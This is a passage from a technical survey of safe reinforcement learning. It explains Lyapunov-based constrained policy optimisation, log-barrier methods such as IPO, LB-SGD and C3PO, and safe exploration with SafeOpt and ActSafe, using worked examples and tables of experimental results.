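The simplest option is to give every state the same slack. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 3, and its episodes last 20 steps on average. Spreading the unused budget of 2 over 20 steps gives a slack of 0.1 per step. If the baseline always goes around an obstacle, and going through it would raise Q_L by 1, the new policy can go through it up to 10% of the time. A policy that used all its slack in every state would have an expected total cost of 3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the budget.

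More slack allows more policies, so Chow and colleagues also considered a linear programme that maximises the sum of ε(s) over all states within the unused budget. Every state counts equally in the sum, but each unit of slack in state s uses up N(s) units of budget. The programme therefore gives all the slack to the state that the baseline visits least. With 2 units of unused budget, a doorway that the baseline crosses once per episode could have a slack of 2, but a corner that it visits once in 100 episodes could have a slack of 200.

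That number is large but has little practical value. The robot could take any action in the corner, but would have no slack anywhere else. It also could not go to the corner often, because L is so high there that any action leading to it has a high Q_L. The neural-network versions of the method use the same slack in every state.

### Improving the policy safely

Safe policy iteration repeats four steps:

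1. Calculate the current policy's expected costs and use them to choose ε and build L.
2. Calculate the current policy's expected return from each state.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected return among those that obey the rule.
4. Make the result the new baseline.

Chow and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is feasible, every later one is too, and that the expected return never falls. Both results assume that the algorithm knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. With that knowledge, another linear programme can find the best feasible policy directly, but it becomes slow on large problems. On a 60-by-60 grid it took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 (about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each).

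The faster method may not find the best policy. Suppose a robot is allowed one collision per trip and uses it on a shortcut that saves one step, although a later shortcut through another obstacle would save five. That leaves no slack, so the rule forbids the later shortcut. Giving up the first shortcut would make room for the second, but on its own it would lower the return, so the algorithm keeps the first.

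### How close the baseline must be to the best policy

Chow and colleagues do give a condition under which the method can find an optimal policy. They first show that some auxiliary cost would make L equal to the optimal policy's own expected future cost, but calculating it requires knowing the optimal policy. They then derive an upper limit on its size:

ε*(s) = 2 T_max c_max TV(s),

where T_max is the longest possible episode, c_max is the highest cost of a single step, and TV(s) is the total variation between the baseline and the optimal policy in state s. If they build L with ε* and the baseline is close enough to the optimal policy, the rule allows an optimal policy, and standard dynamic programming can find it. Close enough means that in every state

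ε*(s) ≤ min{ (d − J_c(π_B)) / T_max , c_max (T_max c_max − D) / (T_max c_max + D) }.

D is the largest expected total cost that any policy could incur from any state.

This condition is very demanding. With a time limit of 200 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and 2 units of unused budget, the first term is 0.01. TV(s) can then be at most 0.01/400, or 1/40,000, so the baseline must already be almost identical to the optimal policy. The second term is zero if some policy could incur the maximum cost at every step of the longest episode, because D then equals T_max c_max. In that case, the baseline would already have to be optimal.

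The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work well without it. It is also hard to check, because nobody can measure the distance to an unknown policy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this. Instead of using ε*, their algorithms rebuild L around each new policy, and they hope the baseline will get close enough over time. They do not guarantee that these algorithms find an optimal policy, but they report that the results were often near-optimal.

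### Grid-world experiments

In Chow and colleagues' main test, a robot travels to a destination on the far side of a 25-by-25 grid. It receives 1,000 points for arriving and loses one for each move. Each step on an obstacle has a cost of 1. The robot can choose any of the four neighbouring squares, but 5% of the time it moves to a random one instead. Each result is an average over 20 trials.

In the first set of experiments, the algorithms were given the map and the movement probabilities. The share of squares with obstacles ranged from zero to a half. Safe policy iteration found feasible policies with good returns throughout this range. Safe value iteration, a related algorithm, was near-optimal with few obstacles but got worse as their number grew. The primal-dual method also came close to the best return in most settings, but began to exceed the limit as obstacles were added.

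The second set used neural networks and no prior knowledge of the map. Safe DQN adapts the deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and safe DPI is a deep version of safe policy iteration. Both train separate networks to predict the future return, the future cost and the number of steps left. They estimate the slack from the predictions at the starting state, then calculate L as the predicted cost plus the slack times the predicted number of steps. For a batch of states, they solve a small linear programme to find the best action probabilities that satisfy the rule, then train the policy network to match those probabilities.

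Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms with budgets of 1 and 5, and with either the robot's position or an image of the whole grid as input. Both learned the task, in some cases with returns similar to those of algorithms that ignored the cost. The primal-dual method often had lower returns and broke the limit more, even after an extensive search to tune its penalty weight.

They also report that once either of their algorithms found a safe policy, every later policy remained safe. Both algorithms started from a randomised policy, though, so they did not have the feasible baseline that the proof requires. The results therefore show that the method can find a safe policy and stay safe afterwards on a problem with 625 positions and four moves, but not that training was safe from the start.

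### Continuous control

A robot's motor commands can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many actions to compare. There are usually also infinitely many states in which the rule must hold. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) proposes two ways to deal with this.

Parameter projection takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, then moves the network's weights to a nearby point that meets a linear approximation of the rule. Because the rule cannot be checked at infinitely many states, the method averages it over states that the current policy visited. With equal slack everywhere, the averaged rule is the same as CPO's limit on the surrogate cost. Chow and colleagues point out that CPO without its line search is therefore a special case of their method. But averaging loses the main advantage of the Lyapunov approach,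 because the limit no longer covers states that the current policy did not visit.

Action projection keeps a separate rule for each state. The policy network proposes an action, a_θ, and an extra layer changes it as little as possible to meet

g · (a − a_B) ≤ ε,

where a_B is the baseline's action and g is the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the action. For a single limit, the answer has a simple formula:

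a = a_θ − λg, with λ = max(0, (g · (a_θ − a_B) − ε) / (g · g)).

Suppose the baseline's steering command is 0, the network proposes 0.5, g = 2 and ε = 0.1. The proposal would raise the predicted cost by 1. The formula gives λ = 0.225, so the layer reduces the command to 0.05, which raises the predicted cost by 0.1. The layer is part of the network, so training can take its corrections into account.

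Chow and colleagues combined both projections with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). PPO learns only from fresh data, while DDPG can also reuse old data, which CPO cannot easily do. They tested the combinations on four simulated tasks with 10 random seeds.

| Task | What counts as cost | Steps per episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
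| HalfCheetah-Safe | Each step above the speed limit | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Each step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Each bomb collected | 15 | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
| Ant-Gather | Each bomb collected | Up to 500 | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it stable, while the primal-dual method's cost fluctuated around the limit. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. On Point-Circle, however, the primal-dual method earned much higher returns with DDPG, though it violated the limit more often, and with PPO it did about as well as the Lyapunov methods on both measures.

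These tests were fairly lenient. The budget in Point-Gather was 2 or 4 bombs out of 8, compared with at most 0.2 in the 2017 CPO experiments. Each bomb also reduced the reward by 10, so the reward alone encouraged the robot to avoid them, even without the limit. Chow and colleagues also replaced the original CPO with a PPO version that has no line search, which is the same as their own parameter projection.

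In a harder test, a simulated robot with noisy sensors had to drive through an office. The cost measured how fast the robot was moving when it hit something. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the alternatives, but every method ended training with a cost above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the neural networks, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict.

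They then ran one of the trained policies on a real Fetch robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It avoided obstacles reliably, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way that had not appeared in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. The policy had been trained in simulation, so the run provides no evidence about the safety of training on a real robot.

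### What a learned Lyapunov function no longer guarantees

The feasibility proof needs the true L and a policy that satisfies the rule in every state. A neural network only estimates L, and its estimates can be badly wrong in states with little data. If it underestimates the baseline's cost, the algorithm will allow too much slack. The policy network may also imitate the safe action probabilities imperfectly, and in continuous control the linear approximation adds another error. Any of these errors can make a policy infeasible, and the guarantee that the return never falls no longer holds either.

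Small errors do limited damage. If the policy breaks the rule by at most η in each state, the same chain of inequalities gives

J_c(π) ≤ L(s₀) + η × (expected episode length).

For example, an error of 0.05 per step over 100 steps could add 5 to the expected cost, bringing it to twice the limit if the budget is 5 and the policy already uses all of it. The excess grows in proportion to the episode's length, whereas the excess in CPO's bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). But η must cover the errors in every state the new policy will visit, and the learner can't measure its errors in states it hasn't yet seen.

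Chow and colleagues therefore added protections to the 2019 algorithms, including a recovery step like CPO's for policies that exceed the limit. They also suggested aiming for a slightly smaller budget than the real one. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, a 2020 revision by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, makes weaker claims. It refers to "near-safe" policies and claims to enforce safety throughout training only "in the absence of function approximation error".

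Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) also write in *PROSH* that the Lyapunov guarantees depend on accurate cost predictions, linear approximations near the current policy and a well-behaved backup policy. Their own method gives the agent a running risk budget and blends in the safest known action when the budget is too small. Its limit on cost during training depends only on how accurately one network predicts the lowest cost achievable after each action. This requirement is simpler, but the guarantee still depends on a learned prediction.

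### Other uses of Lyapunov functions

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning use Lyapunov functions for physical stability, which is a different problem from keeping within a cost budget. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, define safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a car driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. The states from which a policy is certain to return form its region of attraction. To show that a set of states belongs to this region, they check that the Lyapunov function v gets smaller at every step:

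v(next state) < v(current state).

The set must contain every state in which v is below some threshold, so that a system that starts inside can never leave.

Because the system's motion is not known exactly, Berkenkamp and colleagues predict it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. They require v to fall even in the worst case within that margin. Their algorithm starts with a policy that is safe in a small region. It takes measurements at informative points inside the region, which shrinks the margins and lets it prove that a larger region is safe. In their experiments, it improved a neural-network policy for balancing a simulated pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

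This guarantee covers every step of an episode with high probability, while Chow and colleagues limit only the average total cost. Unlike Chow and colleagues, Berkenkamp and colleagues also choose which data to collect. However, they assume that the system is deterministic and changes smoothly, and they must check the condition on a fine grid of states, which becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions.

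Other researchers use Lyapunov functions to shape rewards. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the formula

r′ = r + λ(V(s) − γV(s′)),

where V is the Lyapunov function and λ sets the strength of the effect. For a cart balancing a pole, V could be zero when the pole is upright and the cart is in place, and rise as they move away. If an action reduces V from 4 to 3, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the robot earns a bonus of 1.03. This can speed up learning, but it does not stop the robot from doing anything. Over a long episode the discounted bonuses add up to λV(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so in theory they do not change which policy is best. Kushwaha and Biron call this kind of safety "soft", because violations can still occur.

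### Where the approach stands

Kushwaha and Biron classify only the 2018 and 2019 papers by Chow and colleagues as building a feasible set of policies in a CMDP. Most of the other Lyapunov methods in their review deal with stability, shape rewards or penalise violations during training. Since 2022, the most active area has been combining Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which define a set of states that the system must not leave.

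Kushwaha and Biron find several weaknesses in the CMDP methods. The rule may leave no acceptable action, or may be so strict that the policy stays too cautious. Projection can also bias the gradients and slow learning. The methods still need a safe policy to start from, and a learned Lyapunov function that seems valid on the training data may fail elsewhere.

They also warn that strict constraints can suppress exploration. They describe a method Huh and colleagues proposed in 2020 that addresses this with a separate exploratory policy, which drives the agent around the boundary of the states considered safe.

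## Interior-point methods: staying away from the limit

CPO lets an update use the whole remaining budget, and the Lyapunov rule lets a policy use all its slack. A small error in a cost estimate can then make the policy infeasible. Interior-point methods try to keep the policy away from the limit. They start with a policy well within the budget and change the objective to penalize extra cost more heavily as the margin shrinks.

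The main attraction of this approach is simplicity, because it only needs policy-gradient steps on a different objective. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* that it needs no projection back into the feasible region, no learning rate for a penalty weight, and no simulator that can start from any state.

### The log barrier

The new objective adds a log barrier to the expected return:

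maximise J_r(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_c(π)).

The quantity inside the logarithm is the margin, m = d − J_c(π). As the cost approaches the budget, m approaches zero and the logarithm falls to minus infinity. The larger the constant t, the smaller the margin must be before the barrier has much effect on the policy.

The gradient of this objective is

∇J_r − (1/(t·m)) ∇J_c.

The primal-dual method uses the same formula with its penalty weight ν in place of 1/(t·m). It raises ν only after a policy has exceeded the budget, whereas 1/(t·m) rises as the policy's cost approaches the budget. With a budget of 25 and t = 1, 1/(t·m) is 0.1 at a cost of 15, 1 at a cost of 24, and 10 at a cost of 24.9. This weight doesn't lag behind the cost because it depends only on the current margin m.

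The drawback is that the policy never uses its whole budget. Suppose the task is to make a number x as large as possible without exceeding 1. The barrier version is

maximise x + (1/t) log(1 − x).

The derivative is 1 − 1/(t(1 − x)), which is zero at x = 1 − 1/t. The answer is therefore below the limit by 1/t, which is 0.05 at t = 20 and 0.02 at t = 50.

Raising t reduces this loss but makes the objective harder to optimise. At the best point in the example, the curvature equals t, so gradient steps converge there only if the step size is below 2/t, which is 0.1 at t = 20 and 0.04 at t = 50.

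### IPO: a barrier added to PPO

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) introduced interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which adds a log barrier for each cost limit to the objective of PPO. They believed it was the first use of interior-point methods in constrained reinforcement learning.

PPO imitates a trust region without CPO's matrix calculations. For each recorded action, it divides the new policy's probability of that action by the old policy's. It then maximises the average of

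min( ratio × A_r , clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_r ).

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2 and an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once the action's probability has risen by 20%. This removes most of the incentive for large changes.

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and with a primal-dual method that used the same PPO objective, using ten random seeds per experiment. The tasks were Point-Gather, Point-Circle and HalfCheetah-Safe, with limits of 0.1, 5 and 50. IPO ended with higher returns and lower costs than CPO on all three tasks, although CPO learned faster. The primal-dual method found an equally good policy on Point-Gather, but its results varied more during training. It did badly on Point-Circle, which Liu and colleagues blame on poor starting settings, and had the lowest return on HalfCheetah-Safe. IPO could also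 handle two limits at once, which is more complicated with CPO.

In another test, they raised the Point-Gather limit to one bomb per episode. Both methods then earned almost as much as their unconstrained counterparts, but CPO's policy collected about 1 bomb per episode and IPO's about 0.25. CPO ignores the cost until an update would exceed the limit, whereas a log barrier rewards a lower cost at any distance from the limit. This helped in Point-Gather because the robot could avoid bombs without giving up many apples. If safety and reward conflict more strongly, the barrier can make a policy give up reward that it could have earned safely.

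The untrained policy in this test collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, so training in the main test, where the limit was 0.1, must have started outside the feasible region. The log barrier is undefined there, and the published algorithm has no step for dealing with this. The test shows that IPO can end with a good policy, but not that a policy can start within the limit and stay there.

Even from a feasible start, IPO can jump over the barrier because it uses an ordinary learning rate. In the one-variable example with t = 20, a step size of 0.4 takes x from 0.5 to 0.86. The gradient there is still 0.64, so the next step takes x to 1.12, which is over the limit. The barrier is infinitely high at x = 1, but each step depends only on the gradient at the current point. PPO's clipping discourages large changes in action probabilities, but even a small change can cause a large change in cost.

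IPO also comes with a bound on the reward lost to the barrier, equal to the number of limits divided by t. The proof assumes that any point with zero gradient is the best possible one, which is true of convex problems, since they have no inferior local optima, but not of neural networks in general.

The user has to choose t. Liu and colleagues found that a larger t gives both a higher return and a higher cost, so they suggest a binary search for the largest t that keeps the cost within the limit. Each trial is a training run, and some will end with policies that exceed the limit, so the search is unsuitable for a real robot. Belouadah and colleagues list IPO among the penalty methods that become too cautious or keep violating the limit if their settings are wrong.

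### A step size that shrinks near the limit

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) introduced LB-SGD, a method that follows noisy gradients of the log-barrier objective. It calculates a safe step size before every update, so it cannot cross the barrier if its estimates are accurate. ActSafe later used LB-SGD as its planner.

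Suppose an update moves the policy's weights a distance z. Let b be the rate at which the cost changes in that direction, and let M be the fastest that this rate can itself change. The new cost is then at most

J_c + |b|z + ½Mz².

LB-SGD restricts the distance to

z ≤ m / (2|b| + √(m·M)).

This guarantees that at least half the margin is left after the update. However many updates the algorithm makes, it never reaches the limit.

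A second rule makes sure that the step improves the objective. The log barrier bends sharply near the limit, so a long step could pass the best point even without using up the margin. For one limit, the step size can be at most

1 / (M + 10M/(t·m) + 8b²/(t·m²)).

Close to the limit, the last term dominates, and halving the margin cuts the permitted step size to about a quarter.

In the one-variable example, b = 1 and M = 0, so the first rule allows x to cover at most half the remaining distance. With t = 20, the two methods proceed as follows:

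| Update | Fixed step size of 0.4 | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.12 (over the limit) | 0.875 |
| 3 | Undefined | 0.898 |
| 4 | Undefined | 0.912 |

LB-SGD then slowly approaches 0.95, the best point for this barrier.

### Allowing for noise

A robot can only estimate its expected cost from a limited number of episodes, so LB-SGD uses cautious estimates. Its estimate of the margin is probably too low and its estimate of the slope b is probably too high, and both errors make the steps shorter.

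Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot averages a cost of 20 over 100 episodes, so the estimated margin is 5. If the noise in a single episode's cost is 10, the noise in the average is 1. LB-SGD subtracts √ln(1/δ) times this noise from the estimated margin to keep the chance of overestimating it below δ. If training lasts 1,000 updates and the designer accepts a 5% chance of any infeasible policy, δ is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 for each update. LB-SGD then subtracts about 3.1 and uses a margin of 1.9.

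With this correction, Usmanova and colleagues prove that every policy run during training is feasible with whatever probability the designer chooses in advance, such as 95%. The guarantee requires a starting policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, and the designer must know M and the size of the noise. If either is larger than assumed, the steps may be too long.

Another condition keeps the algorithm from getting stuck. Near the edge of the feasible region, there must be a direction that simultaneously lowers every cost close to its limit, at no less than some minimum rate. This condition fails in a narrow gap between two limits, where moving away from one means moving towards the other. With only one limit, the condition means that the cost must not become flat near the edge.

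Under this condition, the cautious estimate of the margin never falls below c/t, where c is a constant. But the proven value of c falls quickly as the number of limits grows, and a smaller margin means shorter steps and more data. Even in the most favourable case, c is 1/24 for one limit and 1/800 for two.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why measuring the margin m is the demanding part. The log-barrier gradient contains the cost gradient divided by t·m, so an error in the cost gradient is multiplied by 1/(t·m), but an error in the margin is multiplied by roughly 1/(t·m²). When m is about 1/t, the first factor is about 1 and the second is about t. The algorithm must therefore measure the margin to within about 1/t², while an accuracy of 1/t is enough for the gradient.

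The error in an average over n episodes shrinks as 1/√n, so an accuracy of 1/t² takes about t⁴ episodes per update. Doubling t from 20 to 40 halves the reward lost to the barrier but requires 16 times as many episodes.

The total also depends on the number of updates. If the designer accepts an error of ε in the final result, LB-SGD needs about ε⁻⁷ measurements for non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. Even then, it is guaranteed only to find a point where small changes bring little improvement, which may be far from the best policy. Usmanova and colleagues compare this with a known minimum of ε⁻⁴ measurements for finding such a point without any safety requirement. At ε = 0.1, LB-SGD needs 1,000 times that minimum, ignoring constants.

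### LB-SGD in practice

Earlier methods with similar safety guarantees built a statistical model of the cost function, which becomes slow when there are many parameters to tune. On a problem with 20 parameters, one of these methods, LineBO, took over 17 minutes, while LB-SGD took under 3 seconds.

Usmanova and colleagues then tried LB-SGD on three Safety Gym robots that had to reach a goal using only camera images. They combined it with LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on episodes simulated with that model. The policy had about 588,400 parameters.

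To get a safe starting policy, they first trained each robot on an easier task with a larger goal area, then shrank the goal area and continued training. With the version of the primal-dual method that LAMBDA normally uses, the cost rose rapidly when the task changed, because the algorithm had to learn a new penalty weight. With LB-SGD, the robots stayed within the limit. Their final returns were slightly lower, and Usmanova and colleagues write that the safe transfer came "at the cost of limited exploration". They also trained CPO separately on each task, for 10 million steps or more, and it exceeded the limit with every robot.

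The safety proof does not cover this experiment. The costs came from a learned model, which can be biased, and averaging over more simulated episodes would not remove that bias. The practical algorithm also replaces negative or near-zero margin estimates with a small positive number, which lets training continue even when the policy appears infeasible. Finally, the robots had no safe policy to start from when they learned the easier task. The experiment is good evidence that LB-SGD can adapt a safe policy to a harder task, but it does not show that a robot can learn safely from scratch.

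### From a local optimum to the best policy

Usmanova and colleagues' theory covers any smooth reward and cost functions, so it can't rule out convergence to a poor local optimum. Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD to CMDPs and prove the stronger result that, with high probability, every policy during training is feasible and the last one is close to the best feasible policy.

The number of samples needed grows as ε⁻⁶. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with C-NPG-PDA, a primal-dual algorithm from 2023 that needs about ε⁻⁴ samples but meets the limit only on average over training. At ε = 0.1, keeping every policy feasible therefore takes 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants. Another primal-dual algorithm, RPG-PD, guarantees that the last policy is feasible and near-optimal, but its sample bound grows as ε⁻¹⁴ and it requires a simulator that can start from any state.

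For a single cost limit, Ni and Kamgarpour's bound on the number of samples includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. Real training may need far fewer samples, because the bound allows for the worst case at every stage of the proof. Like CPO's bound, it shows how the method behaves as its settings change, but it can't be used to plan how long to train a robot.

The proof works by showing that a policy with a small log-barrier gradient is nearly as good as the best one. This requires the policy network to meet two conditions beyond those needed for safety.

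The first is relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy. It allows some changes to a network's weights to have no effect on its behaviour, but requires every other change to have at least some minimum effect, on average over the states the policy visits. A common type of policy, softmax, fails this condition as it becomes more certain. If a robot turns left 99.999% of the time, a moderate change to the weights barely affects what it does, so the gradient can be tiny even if turning right would be much better. Designers can avoid this by restricting the weights so that the policy always keeps some randomness, which makes the condition partly an assumption about exploration.

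The second condition is bounded transfer error. The algorithm learns about advantages from states that the current policy visits, and what it learns must also be reasonably accurate in the states that the best policy would visit. The size of the error depends on how flexible the network is. A softmax policy with a separate weight for every state and action has no transfer error, and larger networks generally have less than small ones. Any remaining error limits how close the final policy can get to the optimum, however long training lasts.

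Ni and Kamgarpour also ran a small grid-world experiment. LB-SGD, IPO and RPG-PD all kept training safe, but IPO and RPG-PD did so only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. LB-SGD calculated its own step sizes from the data and learned from fewer samples than RPG-PD. It needed more samples per update near the limit, as expected from the theory.

### When people judge the cost

Chen and colleagues extend this approach to problems where nobody can measure the reward or the cost directly. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, learns from people's judgements of which of two outputs is better and whether an output is acceptable. To estimate a gradient, it makes small random changes to the policy, and people compare the results. These altered policies could also be harmful, so the safety guarantee covers them.

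Chen and colleagues first tested ZO-LBPG on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits. ZO-LBPG produced no infeasible policies, while about two thirds of the policies from a primal-dual method were infeasible.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to be more helpful while limiting harmful answers. ZO-LBPG again stayed within the limit throughout and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies exceeded the limit.

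Only eight of the model's parameters were trainable in this experiment, but each update used 1,024 answers with 256 simulated judges for each, or over 260,000 safety judgements. Collecting that many judgements from humans would be impractical for even one update, and the training run had up to 300 updates.

### Following the central path

A fixed log barrier always gives up some reward. Classical interior-point methods avoid this by gradually raising t. The best points for successive values of t form a curve called the central path. In the one-variable example, it runs from 0.5 at t = 2 to 0.95 at t = 20, and approaches the limit as t keeps rising.

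Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that this path is also a good route for neural networks. A policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck at a poor local optimum there. C-TRPO, their earlier trust-region method, stays near the central path but relies on TRPO's expensive updates. Their new algorithm, C3PO, replaces the reshaped trust region with an extra penalty in the PPO objective:

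penalty = κ · max(0, A − min(m, w·m)).

Here A is the surrogate's predicted rise in cost, κ sets the strength of the penalty, and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining margin that an update can use without penalty. In the experiments w was 0.05, so the allowance is 0.5 when the margin is 10 and 0.05 when the margin is 1. If every update used its full allowance, the margin would halve about every 14 updates but never reach zero.

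The penalty also works outside the feasible region, where a log barrier is undefined. If a policy is 5 over the budget, then m = −5, and the penalty applies unless the update is predicted to remove the whole excess. C3PO therefore needs no separate recovery step.

However, this penalty is finite, so a large enough gain in reward could outweigh it. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a large enough κ gives the same best update as a strict limit, but the proof assumes a convex problem. The limit also applies to the surrogate cost, as in CPO, so the true cost can still exceed the budget. They designed C3PO mainly to produce a safe final policy, and it may run infeasible policies during training.

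Milosevic and colleagues compared C3PO with several other algorithms on the eight tasks they had used to test C-TRPO, with a budget of 25 and the same amount of training. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Task | Cost: C3PO | Cost: C-TRPO | Return: C3PO | Return: C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 15.0 | 13.2 | 3,043 | 3,019 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.3 | 12.1 | 2,458 | 2,841 |
| Hopper | 9.9 | 17.7 | 1,674 | 1,621 |
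| Humanoid | 1.2 | 12.2 | 5,389 | 5,746 |
| RacecarCircle | 5.0 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 29.5 |
| PointPush | 20.2 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| PointGoal | 37.9 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 19.3 |
| CarButton | 53.4 | 34.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

C3PO ended within the budget on six tasks. On PointPush, it had the highest return of any algorithm shown that met the limit. On RacecarCircle, it used only a fifth of the budget, and its return was 12% lower than C-TRPO's.

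Milosevic and colleagues conclude that staying feasible from early in training need not reduce the final return and may even increase it. Their results only partly support this. A primal-dual version of PPO achieved returns of 3,033 on HalfCheetah and 5,814 on Humanoid, higher than C3PO on both, and also finished within the limit. On Hopper, it achieved only 240 and exceeded the limit. Some of the training curves they present as support are, by their own description, hand-picked.

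C3PO failed on two tasks, PointGoal and CarButton, where its cost was about 1.5 and 2.1 times the budget. Both are navigation tasks, where cost is hard to predict, so approaching the limit in small steps offers little protection.

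## Seeking information within the safety limit

CPO, the Lyapunov methods and the log-barrier methods all learn from whatever data the policy collects while it pursues reward. As and colleagues call such log-barrier methods, including some from their own earlier work, greedy and argue that they can settle for a worse policy than necessary. The safe set contains the policies that the learner can already show to be feasible. If the best policy lies outside this set, a greedy learner may never collect the data needed to add it.

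Suppose Point has a budget of 25 and can reach its goal by a long route on the left or through a gap between hazards on the right. It has driven the left-hand route many times and knows it costs about 10. The gap would cost 15, but Point has so little data from that side that any cost between 5 and 40 is plausible. A cautious learner has to plan for 40, so it stays on the left. More trips on the left provide no data about the gap, so the worst-case estimate stays at 40 however long training lasts.

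Another learner might give up some reward to drive along the edge of the right-hand hazards, on paths that it can already show to be safe. If the new data narrow the range to between 10 and 22, the learner can add the route through the gap to its safe set, a step called safe-set expansion. The route is no safer than before, but the learner now has enough evidence to use it.

A pessimistic learner judges a policy by the worst model of the environment that fits the data, and an optimistic learner judges it by the best. Ordinary reinforcement learning often explores by being optimistic about reward. Under a safety limit this is not enough, according to As and colleagues, because the data needed to expand the safe set may come from places where the learner expects little reward.

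### Safe Bayesian optimisation

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that deliberately expands a safe set. It deals with a simpler problem than a CMDP. The learner has a list of settings with unknown scores, tries one at a time, and sees a noisy measurement of its score. It has to find a high-scoring setting without ever trying one whose true score is below a threshold h. One of the paper's examples is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where the learner must find a helpful pattern without trying a painful one.

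SafeOpt starts with at least one setting known to be safe. A Gaussian process turns the measurements so far into a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) on the score of each setting x. SafeOpt also assumes that the score cannot change by more than L per unit of distance between settings. A new setting x′ is therefore safe if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

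For example, suppose h = 0, L = 10 and the lower limit at some setting is 2. Then every setting within a distance of 0.2 of it is safe. If more measurements raise the lower limit to 3, the distance grows to 0.3.

In each round, SafeOpt considers two kinds of setting within the safe set. Expanders would make at least one new setting safe if their true score were as high as u(x). Maximisers could still be the best setting, because their u(x) is at least as high as the largest lower limit in the safe set. SafeOpt tries the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between its limits.

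Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting whose score is within ε of the best reachable score. A setting is reachable if a chain of safe settings connects it to the starting set, with each link short enough to satisfy the rule above. If the band of unsafe settings between two safe regions is too wide to cross under this rule, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started, even if the other contains a better setting. Any algorithm with the same information would have to risk trying an unsafe setting to reach the other region.

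Roboticists soon used the method to tune controllers. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to a flying robot, starting from controller settings known to be safe and using no model of how the robot moves. Berkenkamp (2016) extended it to several safety limits at once.

These controllers had only a few parameters, and SafeOpt does not scale far beyond that. It searches a finite list of settings. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 settings and 20 give 10²⁰. The number of trials in Sui and colleagues' guarantee also grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable settings. Even the 4,500-weight network in the 2017 CPO experiments is far too large for SafeOpt.

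The safety guarantee is also hard to keep in practice. The width of the limits in the 2015 proof depends on γ, a measure of how much the trials so far could reveal about the score. If γ = 1 and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure, the limits at the tenth trial are more than 200 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write that such conservative limits can prevent exploration altogether. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had set the limits by rules of thumb instead, which invalidates the guarantee. They propose versions that keep the guarantee with tighter limits, one of which also works in moderately high dimensions.

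SafeOpt treats each policy as a black box, so it learns only one noisy number from an episode, even if the robot runs for 1,000 steps. Those steps also provide 1,000 examples of how the environment responds to an action, which help predict what other policies would do. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn a model of the environment from these examples.

### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

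As and colleagues assume that each new state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. ActSafe works as follows:

1. Fit a model to all the data so far. For each state and action, it predicts the next state and gives its epistemic uncertainty, σ(s, a).
2. Calculate each policy's worst-case cost, P(π), the highest expected cost that it would have under any model that fits the data.
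3. Among the policies with P(π) ≤ d, run the one expected to pass through the most uncertain situations.
4. Add the new data and repeat for a fixed number of episodes.
5. Replace uncertainty with the task's own reward, and continue to choose only policies with P(π) ≤ d.

The model has to be calibrated, meaning that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the true next state is always within a known multiple of σ of the prediction, for every state and action. If the model is calibrated, the true environment is one of the models considered in step 2, so no policy's true cost can exceed its worst-case cost.

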